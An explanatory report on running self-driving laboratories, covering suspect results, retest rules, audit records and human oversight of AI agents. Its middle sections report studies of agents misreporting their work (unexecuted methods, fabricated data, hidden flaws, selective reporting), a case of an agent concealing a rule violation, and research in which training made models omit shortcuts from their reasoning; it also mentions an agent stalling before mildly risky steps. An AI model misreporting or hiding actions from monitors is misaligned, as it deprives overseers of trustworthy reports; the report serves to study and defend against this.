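Suppose a recipe yields 100 in a normal run and 40 in a suspect one. A plain average gives 70. If the normal reading has a standard deviation of 10, and the team assigns the suspect reading a standard deviation of 40, then weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate of about 96. This keeps the suspect reading in the estimate but gives it little weight.

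Suspect readings can mislead the software if many of them share a fault. Suppose one plate has 50 suspect wells with the same recipe, and each reading is given a standard deviation of 40. If the software treats the errors as independent, it will calculate a standard error of only 5.7 (40/√50) for the average and treat a wrong value as precise. It needs to model the fault as one unknown shift that affects the whole plate. The team could also have the software choose the next experiment with and without the suspect data. If the choice is the same, the team can carry on while it investigates.

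Repeating the experiment with another method, or at another site with different equipment, is slower but more informative because it can expose a fault shared by all machines of one type. Manual tests exposed such a fault in the worm scanners.

Rollback means withdrawing decisions that depended on a suspect result. It usually doesn't require discarding everything since the fault, even though the software used all the earlier results to make each later choice. If a bad reading led the agent to try a recipe, and the laboratory then measured that recipe correctly, the new measurement is still valid. The team has to withdraw the reason for choosing the recipe and any conclusion that relied on the bad reading.

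Errors in physical materials carry over into later experiments. If the team grew a cell culture from a wrongly identified colony, every experiment on that culture has the same problem. A calibration error likewise affects every reading that depends on that calibration.

To separate these cases, the laboratory needs a record of what each decision was based on and where each sample came from. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes that AI maintain a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a working database that stores molecules and results along with how the agent obtained them. That system only runs calculations, which it can repeat exactly. A wet laboratory would also have to record which bottle, plate and culture each sample came from.

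On plate numbers alone, stopping the whole campaign is the worst option. GPT-5's campaign ran about 2.7 plates a day. If an alarm means a 39% chance of a fault, as in the earlier example, continuing wastes about one plate a day on average, while stopping gives up about 1.6 good ones. Stopping makes more sense if the samples are irreplaceable or the agent is learning from every plate. A partial stop may be enough, with the agent running only experiments that don't use the suspect reagent or machine.

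### Rules to set before the run

People are more inclined to look for errors in results they dislike. If a laboratory repeats every below-average reading and keeps only the new one, but accepts every above-average reading, the average rises by 0.4 standard deviations even when none of the readings were wrong. With the 17% variation in GPT-5's campaign, yields would look about 7% higher than they are. The team should therefore write down its criteria for an invalid run before seeing any results, and apply them equally to good and bad ones.

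Reasonable rules might allow one repeat after an operational failure and two after a suspicious measurement, with at least one of the two using fresh reagents or a different instrument. If the doubt remains, the result becomes "unresolved" and the campaign continues. Assays differ, so each laboratory should set its limits from its own error rates, as in the table of retests.

The rules also need a deadline. The Barr ruling gave companies 30 business days to complete an investigation, but an agent working at the pace of GPT-5's campaign would run more than 100 plates in that time. A self-driving laboratory would therefore probably need to decide within a day or two whether to use, repeat or set aside a result, though the search for the cause can take longer.

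Discarding data should require approval from someone other than the person or agent trying to get a good result. In a drug company, the analyst reports the numbers and the quality unit decides what they mean for the batch. In a self-driving laboratory, the agent could quarantine data immediately, since that is easy to reverse, but only a person outside the campaign could permanently exclude the data or release them from quarantine. Nobody should delete the raw data. Agents already face such decisions, and one at Carnegie Mellon University discarded a plate.

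The campaign also needs limits on unexplained failures. It might pause after three unexplained failures on the same component or reagent lot, following Airbus, or when more than 10% of runs are unresolved. The Barr court used a similar figure when it agreed that a batch failure rate of 10% or more showed that the manufacturing process needed to be revised.

### What caution costs

Strict rules discard real discoveries as well as false ones. In the screening example, suppose it costs $1,000 to follow up a hit and $50 to check it first with a second method. The second method also detects 80% of active candidates and wrongly passes 2% of inactive ones, but it isn't affected by the artefact in the first test.

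Following up all 28 or so hits without a check would cost about $27,800, most of it spent on false hits. Checking them first and following up only those that pass would cost about $8,200. The check saves $19,600 but loses 1.6 of the 8 real hits on average, or one real hit for every $12,000 saved. If a real hit is worth more than that, as a promising drug candidate could be, the laboratory would do better to skip the check.

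It would do better to give the hits that fail the check a third test and keep any that pass. This costs about $2,700 more, including the extra follow-ups, and recovers 1.3 real hits on average, at roughly $2,100 each. About 9% of the hits it keeps would be false, up from 6%.

The laboratory would then accept any candidate that passed two out of three tests, a rule much like the one the court rejected in the Barr case. For a medicine, a wrong decision could put a weak batch on the market. Here it would lead to one unnecessary follow-up, so the rule is sensible as long as the laboratory adopts it before knowing which candidates would pass because of it.

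## Can the agent's own account of a run be trusted?

A rule that accepts a candidate after two passes out of three works only if the laboratory knows about every test. Suppose an agent runs five tests, gets two passes and three failures, and reports both passes but only one failure. The rule would accept the candidate, although it failed more often than it passed. Retest limits and control charts also depend on someone recording failures honestly, and in a self-driving laboratory the agent often keeps those records.

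In a wet laboratory, an agent can plausibly blame a failed run on bad luck. Suppose 18% of runs fail for reasons nobody finds, and the agent also wrongly dismisses four good results in every 100 runs as failures because they don't fit its theory. The supervisor expects about 18 failures and sees 22, but chance alone would produce at least that many nearly one time in five. If only 1% of runs normally failed, the same four would raise the count from one to five, and chance would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time.

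An agent's account of a run can be false because the agent made an honest mistake, stated a guess as fact, left out results that didn't fit, or knowingly wrote something untrue. These problems have different remedies, and the evidence that agents do each of them varies in strength.

Most of that evidence comes from agents doing research on computers, so it may not apply to wet-lab work. Misreporting could be harder to detect in a laboratory because nobody can rerun the experiment exactly, or easier because instruments produce files that the agent didn't write.

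### Honest mistakes

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 30 research questions from published studies of language models. The agents received the data for each question, but not the original study's design or conclusions. Each agent attempted every question three times, designing an experiment, running it and writing up its findings. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4, scored 46.7 out of 100. The score combines the share of the agent's claims that matched the published findings with the share of those findings that it recovered. About two-thirds of the agent's unmatched claims contradicted the published result.

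Repeated runs sometimes gave completely different results. On one question Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and one zero would give. A supervisor who saw only one of those runs would not have known how unreliable the answer was. The agents date from August 2025, and newer ones probably score higher.

Most errors arose in planning the experiment or drawing the conclusion, not in running the code. One study had tested whether a patient's race affects a model's medical predictions. The researchers first removed every racial cue from the clinical notes, then added a single label and compared the predictions. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other cues. Claude Code scored zero on this question in all three runs. An agent could describe such an experiment accurately and still be wrong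 about what it showed, just as a technician could accurately record an assay that had no negative control.

Agents can also lose information during long projects, because software condenses an agent's history when it grows too long for the model to process. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that, in two case studies of machine-learning research, agents could not use their instructions properly after this condensing. An agent running a laboratory overnight might similarly lose a note that someone had changed a reagent bottle at 2 a.m., and leave the change out of its morning summary.

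### Claims with nothing behind them

The largest of these studies is AutoResearchEval (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*). Its 100 tasks are based on published papers from seven scientific fields, excluding purely wet-lab papers. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task once, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Each agent planned a study, carried it out, wrote a report and reviewed its own work. Another AI agent then checked the report against the code, logs and data files, looking for 45 kinds of failure.

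In 72.1% of the runs, the report described a method that the code never carried out, and the rate was nearly the same for all eight systems. The rate of made-up results varied much more. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each reported them in 3 of their 100 runs, and Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36. Better models therefore seem less likely to make up results, but about as likely to describe the work they intended instead of the work they did. In a laboratory, an agent might write that it had mixed every well three times because the protocol called for it, even if it had not.

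An agent may also invent a reason for an answer it has already chosen. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that this happened in 13% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned before answering. Those rates apply to the study's own test questions. Explaining a failed experiment is different because often nobody knows the right answer, so a plausible guess goes unchallenged. Kimi, for example, gave a quite reasonable but wrong explanation when it blamed noise for an error that the organisers had planted.

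### Leaving out the bad news

The most common failure in AutoResearchEval, seen in 82.5% of runs, was that an agent found a serious flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. In one run, an agent forecasting a building's heating and cooling load noted that its comparison baseline was broken. A one-line code change would have fixed it, but the agent left the fault in place and opened its abstract with a claim that relied on the broken baseline. In 78.1% of runs, agents overstated their findings and hid negative results.

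These percentages call for some caution. Three experts labelled 50 of the runs, and about 85% of the failures the AI judge flagged in those runs matched their labels. Fei and colleagues are also less certain about the group of failures that includes the 82.5% figure, because identifying them takes more judgement. The study has no human comparison group, and human scientists leave out negative results too.

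If the agent's own review describes an unresolved flaw, the laboratory's software could hold back the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. Fei and colleagues suggested this kind of rule but did not test it.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested selective reporting more directly with two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen it before. In some versions they secretly made 20% of the test labels wrong, which limits an honest method to a score of about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100% without having looked at the answers. In these two runs and three others out of 20, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory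 did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither. The reason recorded in its logs for making up data was faster training or prototyping.

Luo and colleagues then examined how the systems choose which experiment to develop or report. They gave each system five candidates whose test scores agreed with their training scores, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. They changed nothing else. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A laboratory agent would make the same mistake if it used yields instead of controls to decide which runs were valid.

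Reporting only successful tests can make ineffective compounds look good. If an agent tests ten ineffective compounds, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The agent's report might describe only that one test, while the instrument's files contain all ten.

### Is the agent lying?

An agent's omissions can look deliberate when they aren't. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory two equally valid ways to score a result and rigged the data so that one gave a lower score. When the instructions listed the lower-scoring method first, the system reported only that score in all ten runs, so it was following the order of the list rather than choosing the higher score.

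Better evidence of deception comes from outside research tasks. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes a currency-conversion agent adapted from an official tutorial. After a tool gave an unexpected response, the agent broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user. In its written reasoning, it had recognised the rule, considered a permitted alternative and thought about what an evaluator could see. This single demonstration shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. A laboratory agent might similarly hide a plate reader's nonsensical output by replacing it with a plausible number.

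A supervisor can check whether an agent's report is accurate without determining what the agent intended. But intent affects what the supervisor does next. An agent that made a mistake may need a better check or a clearer protocol, while one that knowingly hides a rule violation should lose access to the equipment.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which could help a supervisor see why an agent did something, but training can make this record unreliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

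*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses one run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In that run, a penalty did reach the reasoning, and the share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the increase in omissions.

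The reasoning is still worth reading, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But the absence of any mention became weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of runs and never reports one it didn't take. If it fails to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts, a run with none reported has a 1.2% chance of containing one. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%. A laboratory that trains its own agent could create the same problem by penalizing it for every protocol deviation it reports.

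OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some improvements let models do more reasoning without writing it down, while others give them more control over what they write. OpenAI used both abilities as imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, and expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of unreleased models. A supervisor may also not know how far to trust a particular model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its written reasoning, but the test that revealed this didn't exist when the model was released.

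The trend may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training helped in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. But even reasoning that faithfully explains a command cannot show what happened in the tube afterwards.

### How much do logs and code help?

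Luo and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the finished paper. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and asked a language model to identify the flawed ones. Where a flaw was rare or absent, they planted it by hand.

| What the auditor saw | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
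|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did little better than chance when it had only the paper. Access to the logs and code helped a great deal, but it would still make many false accusations if flaws were uncommon. In a set of 100 projects with 10 flawed, the auditor with this access would catch about 8 of the 10 flawed ones and wrongly flag 27 of the 90 sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, so a current one might do better.

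AutoResearchEval gives some support for this. Its AI judge, which could open every file, found 81% of the failures that experts had marked, compared with 64% for a model that read only the transcript. The judge also had tools and a detailed checklist, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

In both studies, much of the evidence came from files the agents produced themselves. An agent that can edit its log can leave out of the log whatever it leaves out of its report.

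### A record the agent cannot change

The laboratory therefore needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent. Instruments can send their files straight to storage where the agent can't alter or delete them. Software can also calculate a short digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone changes the file. All devices should use the same clock so investigators can match a reading to the robot's movements, as VERID does.

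| What to keep | Details | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw instrument files | Full spectra, images and curves, with the settings used | A reported number that has no measurement behind it |
| Video | Time-stamped views of the deck and pipette tips | A blocked tip or a crooked plate |
| Sample identities | Scanned barcodes, reagent lots and parent samples | A swapped plate or a shared bad reagent |
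| Calibration | Dates, reference readings and adjustments | Drift that affected a whole group of runs |
| Software versions | The AI model, its instructions, the analysis code and the drivers | A change in results that began with an update |
| Discarded runs | Every attempt, including repeats, and the reason for dropping it | Selective reporting |
| Approvals | Who approved a step, when, and what they had seen | A step taken without permission |

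Some checks then become simple. If the plate reader measured 96 wells and the report covers 92, software can flag the other four without knowing why they are missing. It can also require every number in a report to link to a raw file. Neither check would detect that a real measurement was made on the wrong liquid.

The agent can still shape this record by deciding what to measure. If it photographs only the wells it expects to work, the set of files will mislead even though each one is genuine. The laboratory should therefore schedule some measurements that the agent can't cancel, including the hidden references.

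### Rules from regulated laboratories

Laboratories that produce data for drug regulators already follow rules of this kind, often summarised as ALCOA: records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Though written for human analysts, most of these rules apply to an agent with little change.

A record is attributable if it identifies who did something, so an agent should have its own account rather than use a scientist's login, and the record should include the model version. A record is contemporaneous if it was made when the event happened. If a fault occurs at midnight, the robot's log from that time meets this standard, but a summary the agent writes at dawn doesn't. The time of an entry matters most for discarded runs, as it does for the drug analyst who spills a sample.

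"Original" means the first capture of the data, or a verified copy. For the flow-chemistry experiment that yielded zero, the original was the spectrum, and software calculated the yield from it. The rules don't guarantee a correct result, since a laboratory can keep perfect records of a badly designed assay. Most research laboratories can adopt these practices voluntarily; legal duties to keep records are a separate matter.

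A reader of the record also needs to know what the robot could detect. In *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026) propose a common rubric for scoring laboratory robots on adaptability and learning, dexterity, perception, and task complexity. They score published systems, giving evidence for each score, and find that most robots that link laboratory instruments still follow fixed routines, with little perception or ability to handle errors by themselves.

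If a robot scores low on perception, a log with no recorded errors is weak evidence that the run went well, because the robot may have been unable to detect errors. The scores describe a robot's general abilities, not what it did in a particular run, so they can supplement the run's record but not replace it.

Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia point to SiLA 2, a shared standard for laboratory commands, as a way to make equipment easier to connect and audit. But collecting the record from different instruments still takes work, because many lack a good digital description of their data and the output of older machines has to be converted to a common format.

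### What to store, and who reads it

Numerical readings take up very little storage. A plate reader measuring all 384 wells every ten minutes for 20 hours would produce about 46,000 numbers. At 8 bytes each, the readings from 480 such plates would fill less than 200 megabytes.

Video takes up far more space. A camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day, so four cameras would produce about 39 terabytes in a six-month campaign. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it all would cost roughly $780 a month by the end. Keeping only the latest 30 days would cost about $130 a month.

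A laboratory could delete most video after a fixed period but keep the footage of failed or disputed runs. It should also keep footage from a random sample of apparently normal runs, because some failures go unnoticed. The retention period has to be longer than the assay. For the worm lifespan experiments, a 30-day limit would leave little more than a week to investigate a bad result.

Nobody can watch four cameras around the clock for six months, so software has to do most of the checking. Simple programs can compare run counts, barcodes and timestamps. A language model can look for discrepancies between the report and the files. Preferably, it should be a different model from the one that ran the experiment, since two copies of the same model may overlook the same mistake.

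A person should also read some reports in full and compare them with the raw files, including reports that raised no alarm. If 5% of an agent's reports leave out something important, a reader who always recognises an omission has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one in 59 randomly chosen reports. At the pace of GPT-5's campaign, with one report per plate, 59 reports would cover about three weeks of work. The reader should draw the sample only after the agent has filed its reports, so the agent can't take more care over the ones someone will check.

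## What can a human supervisor contribute, and which decisions can be left to the agent?

Besides reading reports, supervisors deal with equipment failures. At the A-Lab, the robots stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. If this happens at night, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* QuEra's quantum computers need lasers that stay at an exact frequency. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that when a laser lost its frequency at night, a specialist had to drive to the laboratory.

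### Repairs from a distance

Remote control could save some of those trips. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people steered a robotic arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that responds to pushing, tilting and twisting, while watching video from a camera on the arm. Six people with little experience made 86 attempts at repairs such as picking up a dropped vial. In half the attempts they controlled every movement with the knob, and in the other half they used separate keys for two of the arm's rotations. Repairs were about 26 seconds faster on average with the separate keys. The success rate on an interrupted transfer was also higher with the keys, at 86% compared with 71%, but each mode had only 14 attempts, so the difference was two repairs.

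In a second test, eight people practised lining up the arm with a marker. Fewer than half of their first two attempts succeeded, but all eight succeeded on the sixth. A laboratory could therefore train staff to do this fairly quickly, though they should practise on empty vials first.

Wu and colleagues staged the faults and told the operators what each repair required, so the study mostly measured physical handling. In a real campaign, a person who picks up a dropped vial also has to decide whether its contents are still usable.

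### Knowing how things should behave

Solving the bubble problem at Genentech, for example, took bench experience. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the partners' accounts by the technology company noze, adds that Claude had recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid. It had also found pipetting speeds that Genentech's experts considered reasonable, about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. It needed help only with the bubbles. The team then saved the explanation as reusable instructions, so nobody should have to give it again.

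QuEra's laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, had a similar role. More than once, he stopped Claude from spending time on plausible but wrong ideas. QuEra doesn't report how often this happened or how much time it saved.

People learn this kind of thing by handling equipment. da Silva and colleagues give the example of how a pipette feels when something is wrong. They worry that scientists who train in automated laboratories will never learn this, and that experienced ones will forget it. Their article is an opinion piece, but a study of doctors suggests the concern is realistic. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues followed four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of patients before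 the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

### What happens when people mostly watch

The underlying problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures and takes away the practice they need to deal with them. Experiments have since measured how badly people do at this kind of watching.

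Rare faults are easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As a laboratory becomes more reliable, its reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining faults.

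People also tend to accept a machine's answer, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested scores that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists scored about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

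A third problem is that people learn to click past frequent prompts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings. Many of those overrides were probably correct because the warnings were irrelevant. But a supervisor who approves 50 harmless requests in a row may not read the next one carefully.

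None of these experiments took place in a self-driving laboratory, where reviewers have more time than airport staff and different information from radiologists, so the percentages won't carry over directly. The experiments do suggest some precautions, though. Reviewers can write down what they see in the raw data before reading the agent's explanation. The laboratory can plant faulty runs among those it sends for review, which makes faults less rare and lets it measure how many the reviewers catch. Supervisors can also run some assays by hand every month to stay in practice.

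### How many people does it take?

Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates with 1,536 wells. If each experiment is one well, a person who spent one second on each would need 611 hours, or about 15 full-time weeks, to review a week of experiments. People can only review plates, and they can't closely review all of the roughly 205 that would be produced each day.

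A laboratory that runs 200 plates a day, with the same fault and alarm rates as in the earlier example, would have about ten faulty plates and 15.5 alarms a day, six of them real. We also assume that 4% of plates need a physical repair, which is close to the A-Lab's exception rate, and that someone checks ten plates a day that raised no alarm.

| Task | Number a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
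|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate alarms | 15.5 | 15 | 3.9 |
| Make physical repairs | 8 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Check plates without alarms | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | | | 6.9 |
| Approve every plate design as well | 200 | 3 | 10.0 |

If one person can do six hours of careful review a day, the first three tasks need slightly more than one person. Approving every design would raise this to nearly three people, even at three minutes per design.

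The alarms also miss four faulty plates a day. If a reviewer randomly checked ten of the 184 or so plates that raise no alarm each day, and recognised every fault, they would find a missed one every four or five days. A reviewer who overlooked 30% of faults would find one about every week. Ten checks a day are enough to estimate how many faulty plates the alarms miss, but far too few to catch most of them.

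Nights are harder to staff. Keeping one person present at all times takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least four full-time employees, plus cover for holidays and illness. Someone on call instead would get about five alarms in an eight-hour night and almost never sleep undisturbed. The laboratory could run the inexpensive second test after each alarm and call someone only if both tests indicate a fault. That would reduce the calls to about 1.4 a night, with none on one night in four. Plates that fail only one test can wait in quarantine until morning.

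These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If each alarm takes 30 minutes to investigate instead of 15, investigating alarms alone takes nearly eight hours a day. A laboratory should measure its own review times before deciding how many runs to start.

### Carnegie Mellon: the agent rejects a curve

Three pilots of the Model Hardware Standard, all published in August 2026, divided the work between people and agents in different ways.

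At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with concentration. It used a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras connected to three computers. The plate reader had no programmable interface, so the system used its on-screen controls. Before the experiment, the team created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that didn't respond and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before anything moved. The test was sensible but small. Even if the six faults were a random sample, a system that misses more than a third of faults could plausibly have blocked all six.

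The agent then diluted a dye, which stood in for a drug, and fitted a curve to the readings. The highest concentration was 200 micrograms per millilitre, and the strongest samples saturated the measurement, so the curve fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration to 100 and ran a fresh plate, which gave a good fit. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that nobody took part in this decision, but that the team had designed the agent to judge the curve and adjust the range. The published account doesn't explain how the team set the limits on what the agent could decide.

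An expert would probably have done the same. Still, a rule to repeat an experiment until the curve looks good can hide a fault. A blocked tip can also spoil a fit, and if the tip blocks only sometimes, a second plate may look fine just because it didn't block that time. The first plate can help to rule this out. If each dilution halves the concentration, a plate that starts at 200 also has wells at 100, 50 and 25, and their readings should match those at the same concentrations on the second plate. If they don't, saturation wasn't the only problem. This check needs no new experiment, provided the agent keeps the data from the plate it rejected.

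### University of Washington: the agent asks

Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used an agent to supervise quantitative PCR, a form of the DNA-copying reaction in which an instrument measures the amount of DNA after every cycle. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* explains that the agent watches the curve of these measurements and, when the reaction has reached the right point, asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher agrees, the agent ends the reaction and cools the samples to 4 °C. Anthropic's summary mentions only that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, so the two descriptions differ on the researcher's role.

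The agent does the tedious monitoring and the person makes one decision, but the reaction continues while the agent waits for a reply. Each cycle can roughly double the DNA, so if a cycle takes a minute, a five-minute delay could in principle produce 32 times as much, though real reactions slow down towards the end. The laboratory therefore has to choose what the agent should do if nobody replies. Stopping the reaction is the better default, because someone can usually run a few more cycles later but can't remove the extra copies.

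### QuEra: the agent writes a fixed program

QuEra's lasers are hard to recover because a disturbed laser can settle at a wrong frequency and look stable there. A specialist needs five to ten minutes to correct this. An earlier program by QuEra's staff took about 150 seconds and worked 58% of the time, according to noze.

Claude developed a replacement on a test set-up worth about $0.7 million. One copy of the model proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the program, a third ran it on the laser and a fourth read the log. This cycle ran hundreds of times overnight, while people set the scope and reviewed the work. The result is an ordinary program that runs without a language model. It reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and makes only the adjustments needed.

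QuEra tested the program 100 times on each of seven types of disturbance. It succeeded in 695 of the 700 trials, usually within 0.9 to 5.4 seconds and in 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest type. All five failures had the same cause in the test equipment. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own, and the program recovered it every time. Most wet-lab experiments can't be tested this way. Here, each attempt uses up almost nothing, and two separate measurements show within seconds whether the laser is stable and whether its frequency is correct.

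The 700 trials are evidence about this one program, and they provide little evidence of how an agent would do if it chose each repair afresh. When a decision comes up often and has a clear test of success, a laboratory can ask the agent to write a program that makes it. Once the laboratory has tested the program thoroughly, it can remove the agent from the decision.

During development, Claude often stopped before steps it considered even slightly risky. If this happened at night, the experiment waited until someone came in. noze reports that QuEra's team preferred this to an overly bold agent. The team could reduce the waiting by asking the agent each evening which risky steps it expects to need, and approving or refusing them before going home. The agent could also continue with other approved work while a request waits.

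### Four separate permissions

The same standard connected the agents to the equipment in all three pilots, so the interface didn't determine what each agent could decide. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* distinguishes between judging a measurement, using up a fresh plate and changing a parameter. Separating four permissions is useful because the Carnegie Mellon agent used all of them in a single step. The limits in this table are examples.

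| Permission | The agent may do alone | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operate equipment | Movements within set limits, once the checks have passed | Restarting after an emergency stop |
| Spend samples | One repeat of a failed plate, up to 10% of the campaign's plates | Using the last of any material |
| Change parameters | Concentrations within a range approved beforehand | Anything outside that range, or a change partway through a comparison |
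| Discard data | Quarantine a result and record the reason | Excluding it permanently |

Under these rules, the Carnegie Mellon agent could have run the second plate at the lower concentration if the approved range included it, but it could not have thrown away the first plate's data.

An agent's permission to run a command should depend on what the command does to the sample. Even taking a reading can ruin a sample, as when light from the worm scanners turned a dye toxic. The hardware should enforce limits that protect people, whatever permissions the agent has.

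Limits on parameters should be set relative to the approved plan. Suppose an agent may halve a concentration whenever a curve saturates. Each step is modest, but five of them reduce the concentration to 1/32 of the original. A fixed lower limit prevents this.

QLab, a physics laboratory at the University of Maryland, has a way to enforce such rules. Each command needs an authorisation that matches its exact contents before it can reach the equipment, so the agent can't get approval for one command and send another. A person authorises the sensitive commands. For the others, software simulates the agent's program and authorises it if every step stays within preset limits.

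### Which decisions can wait for a review?

Two questions help to sort decisions: whether the laboratory can undo them, and how soon a mistake would show.

| Decision | Can the laboratory undo it? | When would a mistake show? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a laser's frequency | Yes | Within seconds | A tested program |
| Repeat a plate with spare materials | No, but the loss is small | The same day | The agent, within a budget |
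| Stop a DNA-copying reaction | Usually | Within the hour | A person, or the agent if nobody answers |
| Change reagent lots during a comparison | Only for later plates | After days or weeks | A person |
| Drop a drug candidate | Yes, if someone thinks to | Possibly never | A person |
| Use the last of a patient's tissue | No | Possibly never | A person |

A mistake in dropping a candidate tends to stay hidden. The decision looks safe because the laboratory could always test the compound again, but nobody has a reason to retest one that seems not to work.

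A rough calculation shows when approval is worth the wait. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, r the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer would catch, L the loss from a wrong decision and C the cost of the review, including idle equipment. Approval pays for itself if

p × r × L > C

Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its mistakes. A review costs $10 of someone's time, and idle equipment costs $50 an hour. During the day, when someone answers within ten minutes, an approval costs about $18 in total and is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $520. At night, when the equipment would stand idle for eight hours, an approval costs $410 and the threshold rises to about $11,700.

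The loss from an error grows with the time before anyone notices it. At $100 a plate and the pace of GPT-5's campaign, an error that takes three weeks to show would waste about $5,700. That is enough to justify having the agent ask a person during the day, but not having it stop work for a whole night. At night it is better for the agent to go ahead and for a person to review the decision first thing in the morning, when at most a few plates depend on it. This doesn't work when the agent is deciding how to use the last of a patient's tissue, because by morning the decision can't be reversed.

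### Should a person approve every plan?

Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, told the biotechnology trade magazine GEN that an agent's instructions should include the sentence "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". Agents can then carry out the routine steps freely, and nobody has to foresee every bad idea. But real protocols leave a great deal unstated, so the agent will either ask constantly or have to judge what the protocol implies.

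Having a person approve every plan makes most sense when each experiment is expensive or slow. A ten-minute check adds little time to a worm experiment that takes three weeks. The reviewer may also know something that isn't in any file, such as that last month's serum was poor. By approving the plan, the reviewer accepts some responsibility for it, although what that means legally is a separate question.

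When experiments are cheap and fast, human review of every design takes a lot of time relative to its benefit. Spending ten minutes on each of the 480 plates in GPT-5's campaign would have taken 80 hours. The team found two plates with fundamental design flaws, so a reviewer who caught both would have spent 40 hours per flawed plate. Software could have caught both errors with much less effort. This calculation leaves out any improvements a reviewer might also have made to the other designs.

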